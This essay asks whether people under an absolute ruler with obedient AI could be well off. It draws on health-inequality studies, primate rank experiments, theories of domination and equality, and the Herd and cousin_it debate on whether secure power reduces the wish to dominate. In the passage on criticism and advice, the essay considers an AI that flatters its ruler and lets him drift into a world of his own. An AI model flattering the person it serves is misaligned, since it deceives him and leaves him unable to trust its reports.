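The first Whitehall study examined 17,530 middle-aged men who worked for the British civil service in London. All had steady office jobs and free health care. According to Eric Brunner's *Biology and Health Inequality* (2007), clerical staff were 2.2 times as likely as senior administrators to die of coronary heart disease. Professional and executive staff, who ranked between the two, were 1.6 times as likely as the administrators. Differences in smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure explained only a third of the pattern.

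Whitehall II recruited 6,895 men and 3,413 women between 1985 and 1988. Heart disease, diabetes and depression were again more common in the lower grades, though cancer deaths did not follow this pattern. Metabolic syndrome, a cluster of warning signs that includes abdominal fat and high blood pressure, was more than twice as common in the lowest grade as in the highest among men, and more than four times as common among women.

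The clerks were not destitute, but they earned less than the administrators, and abundance would remove any harm caused by money worries. Poor health may also have kept some men in low grades. *The wear and tear on health* raises this possibility for occupations in general and adds that people in different jobs may differ in other ways that affect their health.

Some critics think that people who inherit sound bodies and minds both rise higher and live longer. Brunner replies with a study of British children born in 1970. By the age of seven, children of affluent parents who had scored low on tests at 22 months had overtaken children of poor parents who had scored high. Unreliable tests of toddlers may explain part of that crossover. And if a poor childhood makes people both less healthy and less likely to win promotion, their low adult rank need not have harmed them.

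Control over one's work may matter more than rank. Among men in Whitehall II, job control, health habits and a measure of how the nervous system regulates the heart together accounted for the whole difference in metabolic syndrome between job grades. The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so they couldn't tell what caused what. They later found that job strain, usually defined as heavy demands with little control, predicted who later developed metabolic syndrome and heart disease.

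If control is what matters, the clerk suffers because his boss decides how he spends his day, not because his boss outranks him. Machines that did all the work would free him from the boss. His health might then depend on whether the ruler also told him how to live.

### Monkeys that changed rank

Researchers can assign monkeys, but not people, to ranks at random for years, and *Upward mobility boosts immunity in monkeys* (2016) reports one such experiment by Noah Snyder-Mackler and others. They put 45 female rhesus macaques into nine groups of five, adding the animals one at a time because females that arrive earlier usually rank higher. A year later they formed new groups from females that had held similar ranks, so that in a group of five former leaders, for example, four had to move down.

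The monkeys had the same access to food and medical care, but rank changed the activity of more than 1,600 genes in natural killer cells, which are part of the immune system. When the researchers exposed blood samples to a molecule from bacteria, the cells of low-ranking animals produced a stronger inflammatory response. Gene activity changed when an animal's rank changed, so poor immunity can't simply have caused low rank.

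But the other macaques also harassed low-ranking females more and groomed them less, which are worse problems than low rank itself. In natural killer cells, grooming helped explain the effect of rank on a third of the affected genes, while harassment helped explain it for only 8%. Mark Wilson, one of the researchers, said that better social support could do as much as drugs to reduce the physical harm of low status in people. The lowest-ranking macaque also spent every day with four animals that could bite her, whereas a ruler's subject might never meet the ruler and might have plenty of friends.

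Earlier experiments had found changes in gene activity but, as *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure* notes, had not shown effects on outcomes directly relevant to health. That study manipulated the ranks of 47 macaques and found that their responses to a vaccine reflected the rank they held when first exposed to it, so some effects of low rank may persist after an animal's rank rises. On the other hand, *Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers* compared 13 females who had been dominant all their lives with 14 lifelong subordinates and found no significant difference in resting levels of inflammation or of the stress hormone cortisol. The sample was small, and the 2016 experiment had also found weaker effects in resting blood than in blood exposed to the bacterial molecule.

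Low rank isn't bad for every animal. According to *The costs of dominance*, dominant male wrasse carry more of one intestinal parasite than subordinates, dominant goats seem to carry fewer parasites, and rank makes no difference in Alpine ibex. Brunner cites a review of seven primate species in which subordinates had relatively high cortisol when they faced more stress and had less support from kin and companions. Most of the harm seems to come from how others treat subordinates. A ruler could probably prevent much of it by leaving his subjects alone and stopping them from bullying one another.

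### Unfree under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to this ruler even if nobody's health suffered. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he writes that one person dominates another if he can interfere more or less at will in the other's choices, whether or not he does. An employer who can sack a woman for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her say what she likes, because she speaks only with his permission. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house.

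Pettit's best-known example is Nora, the banker's wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. In *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, Mantzavinos (2021) has an imagined Pettit discuss her with a student. The law gives her husband Torvald enormous power over her, but he dotes on her and lets her have almost everything she wants, though he bans macaroons. Pettit thinks she is unfree because she would lose her comfortable life if Torvald turned against her. The student later remarks that a courtier can live in luxury and still be a servant. Pettit told *Persuasion* that the Romans made the same point with the slave of a kindly master.

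To be free in this sense, a ruler's subjects would need enough protection to look him in the eye without good reason to fear his power or defer to it, and more money would not give them that. Pettit describes three powers through which a state can dominate its citizens: stopping them from leaving, treating similar people differently, and choosing the laws without regard to what citizens want. A generous ruler might give up the first two and still rule, but he could hardly give up the third. A woman who has a prison built next to her house can put it down to bad luck if citizens share control of the government that built it, but if the ruler built it, she has to live with his decision.

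Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, objects that enough people acting together could overpower any of us, so on Pettit's view everyone is always dominated. Pettit replies that a gang that might form is different from someone who already has power over you. His reply seems right, and a ruler with an obedient machine army clearly has such power.

Kolodny thinks the real evil is being another person's inferior. He considers inferiority less objectionable when it is brief, limited or easy to escape. That would not help people under a permanent ruler. Pettit objects that, on Kolodny's account, Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House* could solve his wife Nora's problem by being thoroughly well disposed to her and regretting his power over her. Pettit thinks the law would have to take that power away.

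### Can generosity make people equals?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a different reason why wealth would not be enough. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she criticises philosophers who think equality means compensating people for bad luck. She argues that movements against slavery or caste aimed to end relationships in which some people could command, exclude or despise others. She thinks two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other, and that nobody should have to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing or grovel for a share of what society produces.

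A ruler who hands out fortunes as favours would fail this test however large the fortunes were. "Private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression," Anderson writes. She worries little about differences in income once everyone has the freedoms needed to take part in society as an equal. How much inequality she would accept depends partly on how easily money buys status and political influence. She might therefore object to a slightly richer neighbour who could choose the government, yet tolerate one who owned a galaxy but had no such power.

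emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019) summarises a later essay in which Anderson distinguishes hierarchies of command, standing and esteem. A ruler who wanted only esteem would probably cost his subjects less than one who wanted command, since they could live as they pleased while admiring him.

John Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, meaning a good that people need whatever else they want. He described it as a person's sense that her plans are worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry them out. He wanted it to rest on equal citizenship, which everyone can have at once, instead of on being richer than others. He also thought that, beyond a certain level of wealth, it would be irrational to accept less than equal liberty in exchange for more money, which is the exchange a generous autocrat would offer. *'Perhaps the most important primary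 good'* (Eyal, 2005) argues that equalising the social bases of self-respect ranks higher in Rawls's theory than his two principles of justice.

But Eyal also thinks Rawls confuses self-respect with confidence in one's plans and abilities. *Rawlsian Self-Respect* (2012) similarly objects that people can pursue their aims without recognising that they have equal civil status. A gardener under a despot may be sure that roses are worth growing and that she grows them well. Rawls himself thought that people get much of their sense of worth from groups that share their interests, so long as citizens also respect one another in public life. So a despot's subjects probably wouldn't lose all confidence in their plans and abilities, though they would lack equal citizenship.

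### What if everyone is content?

Someone who judges lives only by how they feel could reply that enormous gains far outweigh the harm of low standing. Suppose 1% of administrators and 2.2% of clerks die of heart disease in a given period, and better medicine then prevents 99% of these deaths in both groups. The clerks' risk is still 2.2 times the administrators', but it is now 0.022%, about 1/45 of the administrators' original risk.

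Longer lives could make rank look even less important. Suppose a free woman today lives for 80 years at a happiness of 8 out of 10, for a total of 640 points. If she lived for 1,000 years under a ruler at 7 out of 10, her total would be 7,000. Subordination would have to push her happiness below 0.64 out of 10 before the shorter life had the higher total.

This is a strong argument for accepting a generous ruler if the only alternative is life as it is now. But 1,000 years of freedom at 8 out of 10 would give her 8,000 points, which is 1,000 more than she would have as a subordinate. That difference is more than her whole 80-year life was worth. The machines produce the abundance, so the gains justify the ruler's power only if people could not get them without him.

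A drug or a redesign of the brain might remove the remaining distress and raise her happiness to 8 under the ruler too. IEET's *Freedom* describes an argument that this would not make her free. If freedom meant only that nothing frustrated our wishes, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want whatever his warden wanted. The argument is convincing about freedom, but a defender of the drug can accept it and still say she has lost nothing she misses. People who think a life goes well when it fulfils a person's wishes would find the case harder to judge, because she may have wished to govern herself before she took the drug.

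The drug's effect would also matter. A drug that only calmed her body's stress response would leave her able to object if the ruler began to mistreat her, but one that made her glad to obey, like engineered admiration, might not.

The ruler might begin to mistreat her. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that he turns cruel, or that a cruel successor replaces him, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years is about 63%. So anyone who cares about the subjects' happiness has a good reason to want limits on his power, even if they don't agree with Pettit about freedom.

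### Four rich societies

Everyone in the societies below is healthy and has all the material goods they want. The table shows what each view seems to imply.

| Society | Pettit | Anderson | Someone who counts only how life feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind ruler could take everything back but never does | Objects | Objects | Objects only if people are unhappy about it |
| One man is a billion times richer than anyone else but has no power over them | Finds no domination | Accepts it if money can't buy status or political influence | Objects only if people are unhappy about it |
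| Most people despise a minority but can't interfere with its members' choices | Finds no domination | Objects | Objects if the minority suffers |
| A kind ruler drugs his subjects so that they enjoy obeying | Objects | Objects | Accepts it if the happiness lasts |

Rawls would probably agree with Anderson about the two rulers, since neither ruler allows equal citizenship. Pettit and Anderson differ mainly over the despised minority, because contempt can make people unequal without giving anyone power over them.

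Pettit disagrees with the welfare view only about a ruler who could interfere but certainly never will. If the ruler might turn cruel, both views give reason to limit his power. If he permanently gives up the ability to interfere, Pettit no longer objects either. Suppose Nora somehow knew that Torvald would adore her until he died. Someone who cared only about her happiness would tell her to stop worrying, while Pettit would still tell her to change the law.

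## Would secure absolute power weaken the wish to dominate?

A ruler might change from kind to cruel over a thousand years, or from cruel to kind. Seth Herd thinks a ruler with absolute, completely secure power would probably improve, while cousin_it expects such a ruler to get worse. For their 2026 debate about AI that obeys one person or a few, they exchanged private drafts for about a month, each revising his statement to answer the other's. They still disagreed when they published after about ten rounds.

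### A ruler with nothing to fear

Herd accepts that powerful people have often been cruel, but he blames the struggle for power more than power itself. A monarch who lost his throne could expect death, and perhaps torture for himself and his family. Herd attributes most of the remaining suffering to greed and ignorance. A ruler with obedient AI and no rivals would be safe, would have no use for other people's property, and could get a true answer to almost any question. Herd writes that secure power "purifies". He thinks circumstances shape people's characters as well as their behaviour, so he expects this ruler to act better straight away and to become a better person over time.

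Herd's argument starts from the claim that most people are basically good, by which he means that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. He thinks even a slight surplus of goodwill would be enough. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10%, mainly because a sadist might win. He adds that he is very uncertain and that hardly anyone has studied the question.

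Herd's figures don't estimate how likely a ruler is to dominate people. He says in a footnote that the desire for power or dominance is somewhat separate from goodwill. He counts a ruler's wish for adulation or active power among the risks, but thinks some meddling would matter little if the world were otherwise wonderful. He jokes that everyone might have to celebrate a weekly holiday named after the ruler for a thousand years. A ruler who kept his subjects rich and happy but never let them govern themselves could well count as one of Herd's good outcomes.

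### One king and two countries

cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. His best example is Leopold II, king of the Belgians, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese in the same years. The ruler was the same man, so his temperament alone can't explain the difference. cousin_it also imagines a department head who is more abusive to the junior clerk than to the senior one.

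But Leopold's position in the two countries differed in more than one way. He ruled Belgium under a constitution, while the Congo was his personal possession and produced rubber that he could sell. Herd blames the rubber for how he treated the Congolese. cousin_it anticipates this reply by pointing to the early United States, which treated Native Americans terribly even though it did not need their labour. Herd answers that the country wanted their land. Neither case shows how a ruler with enormous power treats people who have nothing he wants.

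The imaginary department head is a better example here. He gains no money by shouting at the junior clerk. He may be in a bad mood with everybody, and hold back only from people who can make trouble for him. A ruler with machine police would not need to hold back from anyone, so his treatment of people would depend more on his moods and wishes. That could make a generous man more generous, as Herd hopes, but it would also remove the restraint on an overbearing one.

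cousin_it also points out that India suffered famines under British rule that killed many millions, and that these famines ended with independence. This is a good reason to give people power over those who govern them. It is weaker evidence about the wish to dominate, because officials can let people starve through neglect or bad policy without enjoying their power over them.

### Which abuses paid?

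Herd says that in every historical example he has come across, people inflicted suffering mainly for practical reasons. One way to test this is to ask, for each abuse, what the powerful gained and whether abundance would provide it anyway.

| Practice | What the powerful gained | Would abundance supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced labour in Leopold's Congo | Rubber to sell | Yes |
| Taking Native Americans' land | Land | Only in part |
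| Russian serfdom | Labour and income | Yes, unless they wanted to be richer than other nobles |
| Large royal harems | Sex, children and a display of rank | Only in part |
| Slaves kept for honour | Standing among other masters | No |

Herd's longest example is serfdom. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles, and some of the worst abuses seem to have come from nobles who extracted more from their serfs to avoid ruin. Deliberate cruelty happened but appears to have been rare. Herd says he learned all this by asking AI models, so his account needs checking. He also notes that the nobles competed with one another for status, partly through the wealth they took from their serfs. This weakens his case, because a noble who needed money to keep up with other nobles wanted rank as well as comfort. Members of a ruling group could have the same motive.

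In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), the anthropologist Laura Betzig compared societies from around the world and found that the more freely rulers could settle disputes in their own favour, even by killing, the more women they tended to keep. This supports cousin_it's view because it links how people use power to how much of it they have. The pattern also appears in too many places to be explained by a few unusually wicked men. But rulers got sex and children from their harems, and a large harem also displayed their rank.

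Herd doubts that sexual desire needs separate treatment. He says an emperor who wasn't very sadistic would rather have partners who liked and respected him. That may be true, but many rulers evidently took partners without making sure they felt that way. A man can keep a woman in his palace without enjoying her unhappiness, if he cares less about it than about having her there.

Slavery for honour is the clearest exception to Herd's generalisation. The masters Patterson describes wanted standing, which machines can't supply. This motive might fade in a lone ruler, who would have no fellow masters to impress, but it could persist in a ruling group.

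Some of the worst disasters under dictators benefited nobody. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He did so by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed in later years, and he killed himself in disgrace. Herd estimates that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. Good advice could have prevented many of those deaths. But it would have corrected the rulers' mistakes without changing their wish to command people, so these disasters are weak evidence about whether a well-informed ruler would lose that wish.

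Fear is the best-supported part of Herd's explanation. In the experiments on destroying money, people attacked a partner far less often when that partner couldn't attack them. Secure rulers should therefore do much less harm than frightened ones, though a few secure rulers might still do some harm.

### What does power do to people?

In a well-known theory, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) propose that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act on their wishes with less restraint, while a lack of power makes them cautious and alert to threats. If they are right, power would weaken whatever restrains a wish to dominate, even if it did not create the wish.

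In most studies of leaders, it is hard to tell whether power corrupted them or corrupt people sought power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem because the researchers chose who became a leader. The leaders decided how much real money they and their followers received. For every 5 units of extra pay a leader took, the followers lost 6. The researchers varied the leaders' power by changing how many followers and payout options each leader had.

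In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more options took more at the group's expense. In the second, with 240 participants, leaders made repeated decisions. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone at the start. Leaders with honest personalities behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

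Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction with the equation

U = L + lx − k × max(x − n, 0)

where L is the money she starts with, x is how much she takes, l is what each unit taken is worth to her, and n is the most that other people consider acceptable. The last term is her discomfort at taking more than that. They assume that k, the discomfort for each unit over the limit, gets smaller as her power grows.

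Suppose each unit is worth 5 to her. If k is 8, she stops at n, but if power lowers k to 3, she takes as much as she can. Suppose instead that she is so rich that another unit of money is worth only 0.01 to her. She stops at n again, even though power has made her less sensitive to what others think. This is close to what Herd expects. But if she is taking deference instead of money, wealth may not lower its value to her, in which case she will still take as much as she can.

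The experiments also separate greed from fear. The leaders had complete control over the payouts, so they did not need to defend themselves, yet many still took too much. Safety without wealth was evidently not enough to make them behave well. We don't know what they would have done if they had already been rich, or whether any of them enjoyed the power itself.

People also differ in how they respond to power. Mead et al. (2018) stress that not everyone misuses it, and studied whether power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic. Bendahan and colleagues mention earlier work in which people who cared less about being moral were more likely to act selfishly once they had power. This fits Herd's view that a ruler's existing goodwill matters a great deal.

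Many other experiments only ask people to remember a time when they had power. In one from 2006, Adam Galinsky and others asked people to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those who had just remembered having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them, which suggested that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective.

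The result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records that a multi-lab project found no evidence of the effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the study in person and with online samples from America and Britain. Only the American online sample showed a trend in the expected direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33, so the data are consistent with no effect or a moderate effect in either direction.

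Other findings on power have also failed to replicate. According to FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, a 2025 replication of a study on empathic concern found no significant difference between 136 people in a powerful condition and 129 in a powerless one. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* lists another failed replication, of a study on how power affects people with mixed feelings.

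The method may be partly to blame. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) reports that online workers dislike recalling a time when they had power, and that the task did not put them in the good mood researchers expected. A different way of making them feel powerful worked better and reproduced an earlier finding. But *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review by Sturm and Antonakis, warns that participants in many of these experiments may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. Studies that give people real power over money are more informative than studies of remembered power, but there are far fewer of them.

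None of this shows what kind of person would become an absolute ruler. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), thinks people willing to seize power are more likely than average to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. He agrees with Herd that such people often behave badly because it gets them something, so they might behave better once their power was secure and everything was plentiful. But he expects security to have less effect on sadism or a desire for revenge. The wish to dominate could be similar, since someone who enjoys giving orders has no reason to stop once their power is secure.

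### Safe people still worry about opinion

In the discussion below the debate, a reader objected that Herd's argument proves too much, because many people are already almost completely safe from physical harm yet are anxious and worry about what others think of them. The reader suggested that a dictator would do the same, and would try to shape his subjects' views so that they kept thinking highly of him.

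Herd called this a good point, but replied that social worries are much less stressful than the fear of torture, and that a ruler who wants people to like him has a reason to treat them well. He accepted that competition for status could continue after competition for goods had ended. He said that being horrible is a bad way to win most contests for status, though it does win some of them with some crowds.

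The objection seems right, and the evidence on status makes it stronger than Herd allows. The Californian staff who learned that their colleagues earned more were not in physical danger, and neither were the nobles at Versailles who quarrelled over precedence. Removing a ruler's fear of death would not make him indifferent to an insult. Suppose a subject writes a popular song calling him stupid. The song can't threaten his position, but he may still be furious, and unlike a pop star who felt just as hurt, he can punish the singer because nobody can stop him.

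Herd expects the ruler to grow by facing such criticism. He will hear people call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, Herd writes, and will almost certainly ask his AI whether they have a point. This requires critics who dare to speak and a ruler who wants an honest answer. A ruler who cares a great deal what people think of him needs both the most, but he is also the least likely to let critics speak safely or to want an honest answer.

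cousin_it, who expects rulers to insist on a yes-man, warns that a flattering AI would let a ruler drift into a world of his own, where other people seem less important or less real. As evidence that rulers want such an AI, he mentions the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. But wanting a machine that never refuses an order is different from wanting one that lies. A general might insist on obedience and still want to know how many tanks the enemy has.

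A ruler could want accurate reports about tanks but flattery about himself. Herd expects an AI to flatter its ruler only on request, but he admits that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this could lead rulers to make the request. So a ruler gets good advice from his AI only if he wants it, and his vanity, which the advice was supposed to cure, may stop him from wanting it.

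### What would Putin want in the end?

Even if a ruler starts out vain, long reflection might change him. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) is a prediction of what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In 2026 the LessWrong writer Habryka applied it to the president of Russia in the essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*.

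Habryka thinks Putin is worse than about 90% of people. But he argues that reaching the top depends mostly on competence, and that authoritarian leaders have to do nasty things to stay there, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals. He writes that Putin probably doesn't enjoy faking elections or worrying about treacherous generals, but probably does love the respect and adoration he can demand. Habryka adds that neither requires Putin's admirers to suffer, and that their suffering probably spoils his enjoyment a little.

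The first commenter to disagree said that plenty of people enjoy having power over others, and that terrorising someone gives a different thrill from being admired. Another said he knew many such people among winners of scholarships for "leadership potential", who boasted about crushing others' wills. That is only an anecdote, but the experiments in which people paid for power also suggest that a taste for power over others isn't rare, although fewer people may enjoy terrorising them.

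Habryka replied that a ruler who liked terrorising people might keep a few around to terrorise and let everyone else flourish. His critic, less hopeful, thought a selfish ruler might have no interest in a large civilisation and might keep only a small world around himself where everyone lived and died at his whim. They disagree partly about whether domination has diminishing returns. A ruler might be satisfied with commanding a hundred people and leave the rest alone, or he might value the billionth subject as much as the first and want them all.

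Historical evidence about rulers under little pressure points both ways. One commenter wrote that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became much more brutal once the checks on them disappeared. They may still have felt threatened, since a man who has spent decades outwitting rivals can keep seeing plots after he has defeated every rival. If so, they don't refute Herd, but they show that a ruler has to feel safe, as well as be safe, for the wish to dominate to weaken.

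Hereditary rulers who never had to fight for their thrones may be a better test. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), one reader who had looked at some rulers under little pressure thought that about half ruled fairly well, while the rest favoured the nobles around them and ignored the commoners. Another reader wondered whether blaming the nobles was just a traditional excuse for bad kings. The sample is informal, but it gives little support for odds as good as 90%, unless AI advice makes a very large difference.

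### Would a ruler reflect at all?

Putin's CEV describes what he would want after an idealised process, not what he would do with power next year. Several of Habryka's critics doubted that Putin would ever go through such a process. Forethought has a similar doubt about people in general. It suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, would expect their views not to change, or would see their wiser self as an unwelcome stranger. People choose advisers who share their outlook and ask those advisers how to get what they already want. Forethought describes people as having "a bunch of things they like, including their own power".

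Habryka answers that a ruler would have thousands of years, and that Putin, who understands the value of intelligence and information, would have to make a deliberate effort to learn nothing important in that time. But as another commenter noted, Putin could become much cleverer without ever questioning his values, and greater intelligence might only help him find better ways to keep people beneath him.

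A long life doesn't guarantee reflection if a ruler might do something irreversible first. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that he seriously examines his wish to dominate and gives it up. If nothing else can happen, he is almost certain to do so within a thousand years. But suppose there is also a 3% chance each year that he has the AI fix his present desires permanently. The chance that he gives up the wish before fixing it is then

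1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

and living longer doesn't improve it. Herd thinks rulers are unlikely to bind themselves in this way because it would mean giving up freedom. Many might agree with him, but a ruler who despised weakness could have a good reason to stop himself from going soft.

### Would he edit the desire away?

Advanced technology might let people change their desires directly. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* argues that the result could depend on whether they learn the facts before they start changing themselves. It gives the example of Hitler, who might give up his antisemitism if he first learned that his beliefs about Jews were false. But if he learned to control his own mind before that, he might make his hatred permanent so that no later discovery could weaken it.

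The essay's author adds in the comments that a Hitler who knew everything might still enjoy feeling superior to someone. Another commenter replies that superiority is a matter of fact, so he could find out that he isn't superior. Learning the facts might change the mind of a man who thinks his ancestry makes him better than other people, but it wouldn't humble a ruler who takes pride in his power, because he does have more of it than anyone else.

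The author also compares such desires to a taste for beer. People who have learned to like beer are glad they did, and people who never learned don't miss it, so neither group has much reason to change. Similarly, people with no wish to dominate would see little point in acquiring one, and a ruler who enjoys dominating people might see little point in losing that wish.

People at the top have less reason than anyone to edit such a desire. Someone stuck in second place could end her frustration by ceasing to care about being first, but the person in first place has no such frustration. Editing would appeal to him mainly if his wish could never be satisfied, for instance because he always wanted a larger lead, or if it conflicted with something else he cared about. A ruler who loved giving orders but was also fond of his subjects might decide he would be happier without the first desire. Goodwill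 could then have the effect Herd hopes for, but only if it was stronger than his desire to give orders.

A ruler might prefer to keep the desire and satisfy it harmlessly. One of Habryka's commenters suggested that people who dominate others want the enjoyable feeling, so a technology that produced the feeling directly would satisfy them just as well. Habryka doubted that most people would accept this, since the same reasoning would turn every desire into a desire for pleasure. The Pennsylvania students who paid for power also give some reason for doubt, because they seem to have wanted their own choice to affect a real person. But nobody offered them an artificial experience that felt exactly the same.

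Evolution could undo the change even if rulers made it. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel says natural selection needs only heritable traits that affect how fast a lineage reproduces. The traits of redesigned minds could easily meet both conditions. Suppose 99% of people edit out their competitive desires, while 1% keep them and pass them on. If the competitive group grows 1% faster each year, it will be as large as the noncompetitive group after about 460 years and more than 200 times as large after 1,000.

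The minds that spread fastest need not be domineering. Schwitzgebel notes that evolution often favours cooperation and could favour benevolence or great artistic taste, though also obedience and inspiring leadership. A secure ruler could stop this selection by controlling how fast anyone reproduced or copied themselves. He could then give up his wish to command people, but he would still have to command them at least on reproduction and copying.
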